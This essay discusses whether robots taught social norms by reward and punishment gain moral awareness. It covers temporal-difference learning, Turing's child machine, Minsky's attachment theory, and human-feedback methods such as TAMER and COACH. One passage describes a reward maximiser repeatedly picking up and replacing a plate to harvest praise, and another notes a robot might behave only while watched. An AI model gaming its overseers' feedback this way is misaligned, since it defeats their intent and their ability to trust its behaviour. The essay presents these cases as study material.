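# Teaching Robots Moral Values by Reward and Punishment, and Whether the Result Is Moral Awareness

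## Reward, punishment and what moral awareness could mean

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number after each action, and gradually comes to favour the actions that lead to the largest total. A positive number is called a reward and a negative number a punishment, but these terms don't imply that the machine feels anything. Engineers can use the method to teach a robot a skill, such as folding towels. They can also use it to teach social norms, the rules that a community expects its members to follow and enforces by approval and disapproval, because a caregiver's praise or scolding can serve as the reward or punishment. Roboticists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether a robot taught this way would have moral awareness or only trained behaviour.

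Suppose a household robot is clearing the table after supper. One plate holds the last piece of a child's birthday cake, which the child is saving for later. The robot can clear the plate or leave it. If it clears the plate, it receives the reward that the manufacturer has set for every cleared plate, but a moment later the caregiver finds the cake in the bin and scolds the robot. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, startups are only starting to test humanoid robots in homes, and experts expect wider use to take years.

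### From scolding to prediction

The scolding comes after the robot has cleared the cake plate, so to act differently next time, the robot has to predict it. It does this with a value estimate, which is a prediction of the total future reward that follows from a situation or an action. Reward and value can conflict. Clearing the plate brings an immediate reward, but its value is low if a scolding regularly follows.

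Rewards further off count for less. The usual formula, which Collins (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives in an introduction for cognitive scientists, multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

value = expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a scolding of −10 weighs −9 if it is one step away and −8.1 if it is two.

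A new learner has no idea what these values are and has to build them up from its mistakes. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, it corrects each estimate one step after using it. By then it has the reward that came and an estimate for the situation it has reached, and together these make a better guess than the old one. The prediction error, written δ (delta), is the gap between the two:

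δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that has just come, V(s) is the old estimate for the earlier situation s, and V(s′) is the estimate for the new situation s′. The learner then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the better guess:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The new estimate is the old estimate plus the learning rate α (alpha) times the prediction error. The same rule works for the value of an action.

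In a numerical version of the cake example, clearing the plate brings a reward of +5 and the scolding brings −10 one step later. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. All estimates start at 0, and leaving the cake is worth 0 throughout. The two estimates that matter are for taking the cake and for the moment just afterwards, when the plate is clear and the caregiver has not yet reacted. The robot updates the first estimate before the scolding arrives.

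On the first evening, the plate brings +5 and the moment that follows still has an estimate of 0, so the prediction error is +5 and the estimate for taking the cake rises to 2.5. Then comes the scolding, and the estimate for the moment before it drops to −5. Despite the scolding, the robot now rates taking the cake higher than it did at the start of the evening. The scolding has lowered only the estimate for the moment after the deed, and it takes another trial to affect the estimate for the deed itself. On the second evening, the better guess is 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0.5, which is below the 2.5 that the robot predicted, so the estimate for taking the cake falls.

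| Evening | Prediction error on taking the cake | Estimate for taking the cake | Prediction error at the scolding | Estimate for the moment before the scolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 2.5 | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −3.25 | −0.125 | −2.5 | −8.75 |

After three scoldings, the robot assigns a lower value to taking the cake than to leaving it, so on the fourth evening it leaves the cake without being scolded that evening. It is responding to anticipated punishment, a negative value estimate that affects its choice before any punishment occurs. Fear of a scolding might have the same effect on a child, but the robot's calculation does not require fear.

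With continued trials the estimate would settle at −4, which is 5 + 0.9 × (−10). But a robot that always picks the action with the highest estimate would never make those trials. It would stop when its estimate reached −0.125, and so would underestimate how bad taking the cake is. Learners therefore usually explore, occasionally choosing an action that seems worse in order to gain information. Here, that means the child loses another piece of cake. Exploration can also reverse what the robot has learned, because the same rule raises the estimates again if the caregiver leaves and the scoldings stop.

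The result also depends on the settings. If the scolding comes seven steps after the deed, it counts for only about −4.8 at the moment of choice. That is outweighed by the reward of 5 for a cleared plate, so a robot with perfectly accurate estimates would take the cake every time. The same happens if the manufacturer raises the reward for a cleared plate from 5 to 10. All the rewards and punishments are on one scale, so a large enough reward for tidiness can outweigh a child's disappointment.

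Animals may not learn on a single scale. Collins describes experiments, first on monkeys and later on rodents and humans, in which the chemical messenger dopamine appeared to signal a prediction error much like the algorithm's δ. But Collins also reports that dopamine signals have turned out to be richer than that, and that researchers still dispute whether one number covers both seeking good outcomes and avoiding bad ones.

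### Stored values and forecasts

The robot in the example stores a few numbers and keeps no record of what led to them. This is model-free learning, and Collins calls the stored numbers "cached" values. A model-based learner instead has a model of which action leads to which situation and how rewarding each situation is, and it calculates values by running the model forward. After a single scolding, such a robot could calculate 5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −4, provided its model included the scolding as a regular consequence.

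The two robots behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the child announces that the cake has gone stale and anyone may throw it out. The model-free robot still has a learned value of −0.125 for clearing the plate, so it keeps leaving the plate, perhaps indefinitely, because it never tries the action that would correct that value. The model-based robot removes the scolding from its forecast, which then comes to +5, and clears the table. This flexibility depends on the robot's model, and a wrong model gives wrong forecasts.

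*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) applies the same division to human morality. One process assigns value to actions based on past experience, while the other derives value from the outcomes that a causal model predicts. On this account, a person may balk at an act because similar acts have gone badly before, or because they expect this one to cause harm. The division is less tidy in people than in software. Collins points out that people also draw on working memory and on memories of single episodes, and that researchers have had trouble matching habit and deliberation to the two algorithms. Planning does not make a robot moral either, because a robot can correctly predict the scolding without predicting anything about the child.

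Both kinds of learner take the reward itself as given, and Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that this prevents them from being truly responsible for what they do. The reward function, which fixes what counts as reward, comes from a designer or from biology, and learning only finds better ways to obtain that reward. An agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes can choose grapes by accident or in ignorance, but never knowingly and competently. To learn a better reward function, Sripada argues, the agent would need a higher-order one, which would also be given. The same conclusion applies to human beings if human agency works this way.

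That is a claim about when blame is fitting, and a robot might conceivably notice harm, or mind it, without being a fit target for blame. Still, it points to a limit on what the caregiver can achieve, because the robot learns what leads to −10 but has no way to learn why a scolding should count as −10. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), which combines reinforcement learning with Aristotle's idea of virtue as habit, gives a more hopeful account. It lists three influences that could shape a moral reward function: other people's disapproval, the agent's scolding and praise of itself, and observation of moral exemplars. By Sripada's reasoning, a robot that scolds itself would still be applying a standard it had not learned from reward.

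### What maturation means for a robot

A robot's maturation is the period, analogous to childhood, when teachers and experience are still shaping its values. The idea comes from developmental robotics, which Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, describes as the study of what allows lifelong, open-ended learning in machines with bodies. Pitti (2018), in *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics*, argues that a robot should acquire ethical rules through its own body, by trial and error and by imitating people, rather than have engineers write them in as a separate module. Its ethics would then develop together with the rest of its behaviour.

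Pitti also wrote that no robot could yet roughly recognise a scene or grasp an object satisfactorily. Robots have since improved, largely by a different route from the one Pitti had in mind. Instead of starting from a blank state, many robots of 2026 use a model already trained on human text and images, which developers train further to output robot actions, as *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains. The entry it describes, in a simulated housework competition, used an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, for 14 tasks because the agent could solve some that the team's own trained system could not. Recordings of people also help. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that, according to the robot maker Figure, its humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9%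 for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour.

The zeros at the start of the cake example are a simplification. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Robotics* that training on language, images and video gives a model general knowledge of objects and everyday activities, but cannot reveal the current scene. A robot built on such a model may well start out with the information that children mind losing their cake, but it cannot have the information in advance that this child was saving this piece. Reward and punishment would then mostly adapt the robot's general knowledge to a particular household, rather than teach it from nothing. Their effect would also be harder to identify, since the robot might leave the cake because of the scoldings or because of the text it was trained on.

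The caregiver also does not have to deliver every scolding in person. Hu and colleagues describe models that take in video of a robot at work and output a reward. Such a model, trained to predict how people would react, could replace their feedback over many more trials than a family would tolerate.

### Three senses of moral awareness

The robot now leaves the cake. Is it morally aware? People who disagree about the answer often mean different things by the phrase.

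Moral awareness may mean noticing that a situation is morally significant. The psychologist James Rest called this moral sensitivity. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, reports that Rest defined it as awareness of how our actions affect others and of the ways we could respond. In Rest's account it is the first of four components of moral action, followed by moral judgement, moral motivation and moral character. Psychologists long concentrated on judgement, but according to Jordan it explains only about 10–15% of the variation in moral behaviour. A person also has to notice a moral problem before judging it. Jordan's example is a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s who looked at photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against recalling the car.

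Researchers measure moral sensitivity by counting what people notice without prompting. In one test, dental students observe a consultation and take the dentist's part, and are scored on whether they recognise issues such as the patient's grasp of their own condition. In another, viewers of a television report on a hit-and-run accident identified on average fewer than 4 of 11 ethical issues and fewer than 2 of the 6 parties affected. Researchers disagree about the definition of moral sensitivity. Some count recognition alone, some add a sense that the issue is important, and Rest held that moral thought always involves some feeling. Recognition alone is the useful definition for robots, because it can be tested without first settling whether a robot feels. Even by this definition, the model-free robot does poorly, because its −0.125 is the same type of number as its estimate for bumping into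 a chair. A robot that runs on a language model might name the child as an affected party, and this kind of test would give it credit for doing so.

Moral awareness can also mean acting for moral reasons, such as leaving the cake because it belongs to the child, who wants it. A penalty of −10 alone does not convey such reasons. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes corrections that include them. When the learning agent violates an obligation, a "moral judge", who can be a human, names the obligation and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent adds the pair to its stock of reasons, and its reasoning will agree with the correction in every later situation with the same morally relevant facts. The caregiver would in effect be telling the robot to leave the plate because someone is saving the food on it, a reason that applies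 to a sandwich as well as a cake. Philosophers can reasonably require more than applying a stored reason before they accept that the agent acts for that reason.

The last sense is feeling concern for others. This requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, but sentience isn't enough, because distress can be entirely about oneself. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026) describes a 1964 experiment in which monkeys pulled a chain for food until the experimenters rewired it so that each pull also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most of the monkeys went hungry rather than pull. They may have felt concern, or they may equally have been weighing reward against punishment like the cake robot, with the other monkey's shrieks as the punishment. Observations of six-month-old babies are a little easier to interpret. When another baby cried, few became upset themselves,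 and they tended to lean towards the other child, gesture or touch it.

A person can be morally aware in one of these senses but not another. For example, a swindler notices distress very well but feels no concern, and a baby may feel concern long before it can act on a reason.

### Four views

The developmental view is that a robot can come to have values as a child does, through a long upbringing among people, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it. The behavioural view is that a robot that reliably does the right thing has all the moral awareness anyone needs to ask of it. The reasons view is that even a reliable robot is not acting morally if it leaves the cake only because it predicts a scolding, since it is not acting on what makes taking the cake wrong. The feeling view is that only something that can feel can be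 morally aware. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) comes close to this view in proposing to ground a robot's morality in internal values that arise from its own body.

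## The view that a robot can be raised to have values as a child is

The developmental view starts from how people acquire their own values. Children learn not to take other people's cake because caregivers approve of some actions and disapprove of others, and few people would call the resulting values fake. If approval and disapproval can give a child real values, they should be able to do the same for a robot with the right learning mechanisms. A critic who objects that the robot has only been trained has to explain why the objection doesn't also apply to the child.

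The argument assumes that children acquire morality in this way, which studies of children and of brain-damaged patients can test. It also assumes that engineers can build the machinery, though most of the view's supporters, including Turing from the start, have thought this would take more than reward and punishment.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted a machine that could pass for a human being in a written conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, some sixty people would need fifty years to write it, so he wanted a quicker method. He saw an adult mind as the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of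 blank sheets". The first attempt would probably fail, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, in a process similar to evolution but faster.

Turing defined reward and punishment by their effects. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to. Neither definition requires the machine to have feelings. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

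Teaching by reward and punishment alone is hard because each signal carries so little information. Turing argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, is hit for every wrong guess, and would end up very sore. A signal that is either praise or scolding carries at most one bit, so twenty of them can at most single out one rule from about a million (2²⁰), and only if each rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Real scoldings convey far less, because the tenth scolding about cake adds almost nothing to the ninth.

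Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, mainly a language. Reward and punishment would teach the machine to obey orders in that language, and the teacher would then use orders for most of the remaining teaching. Suppose the machine has stored the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine derives the command to do its homework from these two facts, and it is built to carry out any command it classes as well established.

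This solves the information problem but provides little moral education, since the machine does its homework because the teacher says to. Turing was trying to produce intelligence, not morality, and later roboticists applied his idea to ethics. Two of his remarks matter for their work. He said that a teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the pupil, so a caregiver can't look inside the robot to see whether it has learned to leave saved food alone or to leave plates alone while the caregiver is in the room. He also said that learned behaviour is never completely certain, because if it were, the machine could not unlearn it.

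### How a word becomes a punishment

Turing's machine has a built-in punishment signal, but to a new robot a caregiver's "bad" is only a noise. The engineer Pentti Haikonen built a small three-wheeled robot, XCR-1, whose design suggests how that noise could come to work as punishment. XCR-1 has gripper hands and simple hearing and vision, and it runs without a microprocessor or a program. Its artificial neurons learn by association. A shock sensor, made from a toy's earphone and bolted to the body, registers a blow as punishment, and a "petting" sensor on top registers reward.

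Doan, in *Pentti Haikonen's architecture for conscious machines*, explains how the neurons form associations. Each neuron has a main input, which can switch it on from the beginning, and thousands of associative inputs, which at first can't. When an associative input is repeatedly active together with the main one, the connection latches. After that, the associative inputs can switch the neuron on without the main input.

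Suppose the main input now comes from the shock sensor and the associative inputs come from the microphone. The teacher says "bad" each time the robot is hit. After enough repetitions the connections latch, and the word alone triggers the reaction to a blow. If the teacher then says "bad" while the robot is looking at the cake plate, the sight of the plate can become linked to the same reaction, even though nobody has hit the robot near a cake.

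In Haikonen's own demonstration, the teacher spoke the name of an absent object while hitting or petting the robot, XCR-1. The name evoked the robot's stored visual pattern for the object, and the robot associated the punishment or reward with that pattern. XCR-1 normally approaches anything it sees, but when it later met an object with a negative value, it kept away and spoke the object's name and value. *Haikonen's comment on article by Doan* adds that such a machine has no rule for avoiding damage. Signals from its damage detectors interrupt whatever it is doing, which allows other activity to take over, and the machine learns avoidance from there.

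The value estimates in the cake example can have the same effect. Suppose that blows have brought the estimate for the moment of hearing "bad" down to −8. The robot touches a plate, for which it gets no reward and predicts none, and then hears the word. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × (−8) − 0 = −7.2, so the estimate for touching the plate falls even though no blow follows. If blows never follow the word again, its own estimate shrinks toward zero, from −8 to −4 to −2 at a learning rate of 0.5, and the word gradually stops working as a punishment. In Doan's description the connections latch permanently, so a machine built that way might instead keep avoiding things long after the reason had gone.

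Obeying a prohibition requires much more than avoiding an object. Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2018) studied how the childlike humanoid robot iCub could learn the word "no" from people who talked to it freely. "No" is among the first ten words that children use, but it doesn't refer to anything a child can see or hear, so pairing it with an object can't teach its meaning. The experiments suggested that a robot could pick the word out of a teacher's prohibitions and connect it with a negative internal state. They also cast doubt on learning only from things that happen at the same time, because in real prohibitions the word and the event it concerns don't coincide neatly.

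### Learning what to want

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that children learn different things from the people closest to them than from strangers or from trial and error. In *Attachments and Goals*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) imagines a girl called Carol filling a cup with mud to make a pretend cake. She tries a fork, which doesn't work, and then a spoon, which does, so she learns how to achieve her goal. Then a stranger scolds her, and she runs to her mother in fright. She will probably avoid that spot in future, but she still wants to play with mud. When her mother is appalled at the mess, however, Carol feels ashamed and learns that playing with mud was not a good thing to want.

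Minsky uses "imprimer" for a person to whom a child has become attached. In his account, praise raises a goal in the child's priorities only when an imprimer is present. His reason is evolutionary. If any stranger's praise could change a child's high-level goals, a stranger could get the child to do anything.

The evidence that attachment sets goals is mostly indirect. Minsky knew of no part of the brain that does this. When an imaginary student in the chapter admits to being swayed by compliments even from people he doesn't respect, Minsky concedes that attachment would be only part of the explanation. The chapter cites the psychiatrist John Bowlby's report that infant monkeys separated from their mothers for six days still showed effects two years later. This is good evidence that attachment matters to development, but much weaker evidence that it sets goals.

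Still, the distinction is useful for the cake robot. The robot learned only about means, while its reward for a cleared plate stayed at +5. Minsky's second kind of learning would change that reward. If the caregiver's disapproval turned the reward for clearing away saved food into −1, the robot would leave the cake even if it expected no scolding. Psychologists use the term "internalisation" for keeping to a norm without expecting outside reward or punishment.

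To learn like this, a robot needs goals that learning can alter, stored separately from its estimates of how to reach them. It must also recognise its caregivers reliably, because anyone it mistook for one, such as a visitor to the house, could rewrite its goals. Finally, it must work out which goal a scolding was about. A caregiver who scolds it for clearing the table might object to its tidiness, to its touching food, or only to its clearing the table while people are still sitting there.

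Finally, the caregiver's opinion has to matter to the robot. Bowlby concluded that children become attached to people less for feeding them than for responding quickly and intensely, and a robot could measure the speed and intensity of a response. Hiolle's doctoral thesis models attachment in a robot as an interaction between comfort and arousal, which rises with stimulation such as novelty. Such a mechanism could explain why a robot returns to a particular person when a situation overwhelms it. But that person's praise would change the robot's goals only if the robot also had the link that Minsky conjectured. Attachment also does not guarantee a good teacher, since Minsky notes that badly mistreated children may remain attached to the people who mistreat them.

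Minsky's account of conscience follows from this. An older child can predict how an absent imprimer would react, and people call this prediction a moral sense or conscience. A child who also gained control of the machinery that raises and lowers goals could praise and censure itself, and might eventually replace the values it was taught. Sripada's objection to reward learning would still apply, because the rule that a caregiver's praise raises a goal is itself built in, by evolution in the child and by a designer in the robot. But the objection gives no reason to treat the two differently, and the developmental view requires only that we treat them alike.

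The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has suggested the reverse relation, in which the machine cares for people as a mother cares for her infant. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which concerns neural networks rather than robots, identifies a risk that seems to affect both arrangements. People at first accept moral teaching unconditionally, whether from Seneca's letters or *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and refine it with experience. The risk is that a machine's standard of what is acceptable will follow such sources instead of the other person's experience. A robot attached to its caregiver could make this mistake if it attended to the scolding and ignored the child who had lost the cake.

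### An upbringing through the body

Balkenius and colleagues give the most complete account of what raising a moral robot would involve. They imagine a robot that sees one person hit another, and they ask what it would need in order to object or step in on the basis of its own values. They list seven competences.

The first is a set of values based in the robot's own body, modeled with simulated hormones, and the second is a period of growing up among people. Robots raised differently should then behave differently when they see the blow, and researchers could compare them.

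The third competence is social emotion, which Balkenius and colleagues define through expectations. Fear is the expectation of something bad, and relief follows when it doesn't happen. The value of the new emotional state is the value of what happened minus the value of what the robot expected. A robot that expects a scolding worth −10 and escapes it ends up at +10, which is relief. If it expects praise worth +5 and hears nothing, it ends up at −5, which is frustration. They point out that this difference is closely related to the prediction error in reinforcement learning. Shame is then the expectation of social punishment, such as contempt or ridicule, and pride is the expectation of praise.

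Minsky means something different by shame than Balkenius and colleagues do. His chapter quotes Aristotle, who wrote that a person who feels shame shrinks from the disgrace itself and not from its consequences. The robot that Balkenius and colleagues describe feels shame because it anticipates social punishment, which is a consequence of disgrace, and nothing in their definition would lead it to revise its goals.

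The other four competences allow the robot to learn from what happens to other people. By observation, it can lower its value for hitting when a victim cries out, using the same update as if it had done the hitting itself. But observation can be ambiguous. The robot might come to think worse of the attacker, or of the victim as the sort of person who gets hit, so it needs to perceive causes to tell who did what to whom. It also has to learn what each action leads to, as a model-based learner does, and to search that knowledge in reverse, from an outcome it wants, such as an end to the crying, to an action that produces it. Finally, to tell whether it is helping or getting in the way, the robot must infer other people's goals by working out which goal would have produced the movements it sees.

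Balkenius and colleagues argue that such a robot would be a true moral agent within the scope of its experience, because its judgements would come from its own valuations and history. They did not build one. They admit that hitting is an easy case, and contrast it with flying a flag upside down in a community that considers this terrible. The flag shows no pain, and its importance is symbolic, so a robot without language would struggle to learn the norm. The cake case falls in between, because the child's distress is plain but may come hours later, when the robot is in another room. The robot would also learn its morality from the people it happened to live with, who may not set a good example.

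Pitti also emphasises the body, drawing on the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's "like me" hypothesis, which holds that infants understand other people's actions through the actions they can perform themselves. A robot would learn to predict the results of its own movements and then use those predictions to infer the intentions of others. Because it would hold explicit hypotheses about its situation and revise them when they failed, people could trace its decisions and it could explain them. Pitti accepts that this approach requires letting the robot act freely and sometimes fail. The robot may also pick up people's biases and taboos along with their social rules. Pitti offers no experiment either, and the "like me" hypothesis fits some cases better than others. A robot with arms may well recognise a child's reach for a plate as similar to its own movements, but it is harder to see how a robot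 that never eats could understand the child's anticipation of cake in the same way.

### When punishment gets in the way

Such an upbringing may need to limit punishment, which one experiment found can do more harm than good, although the task had nothing to do with morality. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, simulated an arm of the small humanoid robot NAO, reduced to a shoulder and an elbow joint. The arm had to learn to move its hand to within 10 millimetres of a target. In one condition it received only a reward for success. In a second, it was also punished whenever a joint entered the last 10% of its range, where a real joint might be damaged. In a third, the learner had an additional sense that told it when joints were strained, just as it could sense their positions, but this didn't affect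 the reward. The fourth combined the punishment with the additional sense.

To give each condition a fair chance, the researchers searched for good settings over 50 generations of 32 candidates each, then trained the best ones from ten random starting points. The search selected a punishment of −0.1, the milder of the two options, and a reward of 10. Even so, adding punishment to reward made learning speed 44% worse, while final accuracy was about the same. The arm punished for straining its joints strained them about 50% more during learning than the unpunished arm.

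Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from adding reward and punishment together. A reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 gives the same total as a reward of 10 with no punishment, so the learner can't tell a large success that was heavily punished from a small success. The arm that sensed the strain without being penalised for it did best. Its positioning error was 31% lower than with reward only, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The harm from punishment may also depend on the set-up. Tamosiunaite and colleagues, whose earlier work the paper reviews, found that punishing a reaching arm at its joint limits made it learn faster when the reward also guided it towards the target.

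The result is more a warning about method than a finding about moral education. If it applies here at all, it suggests letting the robot perceive the child's distress, not only subtracting that distress from its reward for tidiness.

### Praise and scolding as messages

A caregiver reacts to what the robot does, often a little late, rather than calculating rewards in advance. The survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* notes that such live feedback is usually easier to provide than a well-designed reward function, and that it can make learning faster and exploration safer. But scolding a robot still doesn't show it what it should have done instead, which is a milder version of Turing's complaint.

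Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced one of the best-known methods, TAMER, in 2009. A person watches the learner and signals approval or disapproval. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads the credit for each signal over the learner's last few actions. From these examples it learns to predict what signal the person would give for any action in any situation, and the learner picks the action with the best prediction. The predictor is an early example of a reward model, a learned substitute for people's feedback. TAMER assumes that the teacher has already considered an action's consequences, so it doesn't try to predict later signals. If the caregiver objects as soon as the robot reaches for the cake, the robot can learn from that objection directly, without needing a second evening to connect a later punishment to the reaching.

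But a teacher's reactions change as the learner improves. When the robot first leaves the cake alone, the caregiver is delighted. By the twentieth time, nobody remarks on it. If TAMER treated the silences as neutral feedback, its prediction for leaving the cake would sink, though the robot was behaving as well as ever. James MacGlashan and colleagues showed in 2017 that people's feedback does depend on what the learner currently tends to do, and they designed COACH to take account of this. COACH treats the signal as a comment on the robot's current policy, that is, its present rule for choosing actions. More exactly, it reads the signal as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

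A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average value of the robot's current behaviour in that situation. In the cake example, taking the cake is worth −4 in the long run and leaving it is worth 0. A robot that takes the cake 80% of the time averages −3.2, so leaving it has an advantage of +3.2, and a good teacher would praise it warmly. Once the robot takes the cake only 5% of the time, its average is −0.2. Leaving the cake then has an advantage of +0.2, while taking it has an advantage of −3.8. Under COACH's model of feedback, a good teacher therefore praises less warmly and scolds more sharply as the robot improves. MacGlashan and colleagues used the method to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

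Experiments on how people teach raise a deeper difficulty for the idea of rearing a robot by reward and punishment. They suggest that people use praise as a message, meaning roughly "that was the right thing to do". Teachers could instead exploit the learner's tendency to repeat what is positive and avoid what is negative, which *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes as being as basic to psychological theory as gravity is to physics. They would then choose their rewards so that a learner who collects as many as possible ends up behaving well. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) used a virtual animal-training task in which the two strategies call for different feedback. People judged single actions in one experiment and trained a learner over time in another, and the results of both supported the message account. *People Teach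 With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reached the same conclusion from three further sets of experiments.

A robot that mistakes these messages for rewards can exploit them. Suppose the caregiver mutters disapproval (−1) when the robot picks up the cake plate and praises it (+2) for putting the plate back. A person would understand that the plate should be left alone. But a reward maximiser with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep picking the plate up and putting it back, because doing so for ever is worth (−1 + 0.9 × 2) / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.2, while leaving it alone is worth 0. People can fail to teach even very small tasks. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) cites an experiment in which people failed to teach simple learners, both model-free and model-based,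 to follow a trail across a three-by-three grid.

People also seem to expect one another to attend to the message of a punishment. Mott and Solomon (2025) considered cases in which someone received a punishment directed at an action but believed it was directed at them as a person, or the reverse. Observers predicted the recipient's behaviour based on what the recipient believed. These predictions are not evidence of how recipients actually behave, but they fit the view that a learner has to interpret punishment.

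Supporters of the developmental view can reply that a robot could learn to interpret a scolding as well. After the first scolding, for example, the robot might consider two explanations equally likely: the caregiver wants no plates cleared during supper, or wants only saved food left alone. It then clears an empty plate, and the caregiver doesn't react. The robot can learn from this silence too. If silence has a probability of 0.1 under the first explanation and 0.9 under the second, the second is now 90% likely.

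Language lets the teacher go further. In the simulations of *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), instructions such as "leave that plate" worked best when the speaker knew which situation the listener would face, while descriptions of what is valuable, such as "saved food matters", worked best when the listener might face many different situations. The listener could also infer from the speaker's words both what the speaker valued and how far ahead the speaker was thinking. No people took part in the simulations, so it is an open question how well these results hold for real conversation.

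The reply makes the developmental view a more plausible account of how a robot could find out what its caregivers want. It also changes the role of punishment, because a scolding that serves as evidence no longer has to hurt the robot or take anything away from it. But the reply doesn't explain why the robot would act on what it finds out. Either a designer must give it the goal of doing what its caregivers want, or the caregivers must instil that goal in roughly the way Minsky imagined.

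Robot training has moved towards feedback that carries more information than "good" or "bad". In a system that Jianlan Luo and colleagues published in 2025, a person watches a robot arm practise and takes over when it is about to go wrong. The robot learns from these corrections and from its own attempts, with a reward for completing the task. After one to two and a half hours of practice, it succeeded almost every time at tasks such as assembling parts of a computer. Later that year, the company Physical Intelligence described Recap, a method that combines demonstrations, operators' corrections and the robot's own experience. On some of its hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures.

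These robots were learning skills, not manners, but a caregiver could correct the cake robot the same way, by guiding its gripper to put the plate back on the table. Unlike a scolding, the correction would show the robot what to do with that plate. The robot would still have to learn from another source that a child was saving the cake.

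## The view that reliable moral behaviour is enough

The behavioural view holds that a robot needs to behave reliably in morally acceptable ways, and that engineers can leave open whether it is aware of anything moral. This view starts from the practical interests of the people who live with the robot. A family wants the child's birthday cake to still be there in the morning, and it matters little to them whether the robot learned to leave the cake alone through something like a childhood or because an engineer typed in a rule.

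Many engineers accept reliable moral behaviour as enough for a working policy and take no position on moral awareness. A stronger version of the view says that reliable behaviour is also the only evidence of moral awareness anyone could have. Arguments for the working policy give little support to this stronger claim, though people easily move from one to the other.

### How much morality a machine needs

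In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2006) distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has morally significant effects, such as the robot jockeys that replaced young boys in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent is designed to behave safely or honestly, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to work out what to do. A full ethical agent, such as an ordinary adult, can also justify its judgements, and people usually assume that it has consciousness, intentions and free will. Moor did not expect the dispute over whether a machine could be a full agent to be settled soon, and advised engineers to work on limited explicit agents in the meantime.

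Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen (2009), in *Moral Machines*, described a similar middle ground that they called functional morality. A machine with only operational morality behaves well because its designers foresaw the situation and chose the response. A machine with functional morality can itself assess some of the morally significant features of a situation and respond to them. Wallach and Allen plotted machines on two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and almost no moral sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical questions may be the reverse.

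The robot that learned to leave the cake alone by being scolded is closer to the autopilot, because it chooses for itself without recognizing that the choice is moral. In Moor's terms, it is an implicit ethical agent whose constraint came from a caregiver instead of a designer.

### From behaviour to moral status

The bolder version might find support in the philosopher John Danaher's ethical behaviourism. Smids (2020) explains in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* that Danaher thinks people should give a robot significant moral status if it consistently behaves much like a being that has that status. A being has moral status if there are ethical limits on how others may treat it. Danaher's main reason is that nobody has direct access to another creature's inner life, so everyone already relies on behaviour to decide which creatures to protect. Sentience may still be what ultimately matters,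 but behaviour is sufficient evidence for it. If a robot behaves like a mouse, and that behaviour is what justifies our duties to the mouse, consistency requires us either to accept the same duties to the robot or to reconsider our duties to the mouse.

This is a theory about what people owe a robot, whereas moral awareness concerns how the robot deals with others. A mouse has moral status, but nobody expects it to notice that a cake belongs to someone. To support the bolder version, the argument would need the premise that a robot that behaves like a morally aware person is morally aware.

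How well behaviour shows moral awareness depends on what "morally aware" means. Behaviour is fair evidence that a robot notices moral issues, since tests of people's moral sensitivity rely on it too. Whether the robot acts for moral reasons is harder to tell. A considerate person and one who fears a scolding may both leave a cake alone every evening for years, and an observer could tell them apart only by changing the situation, for instance by removing any chance of a scolding. Felt concern is even harder to establish from behaviour, because a manufacturer can build a robot to sound concerned.

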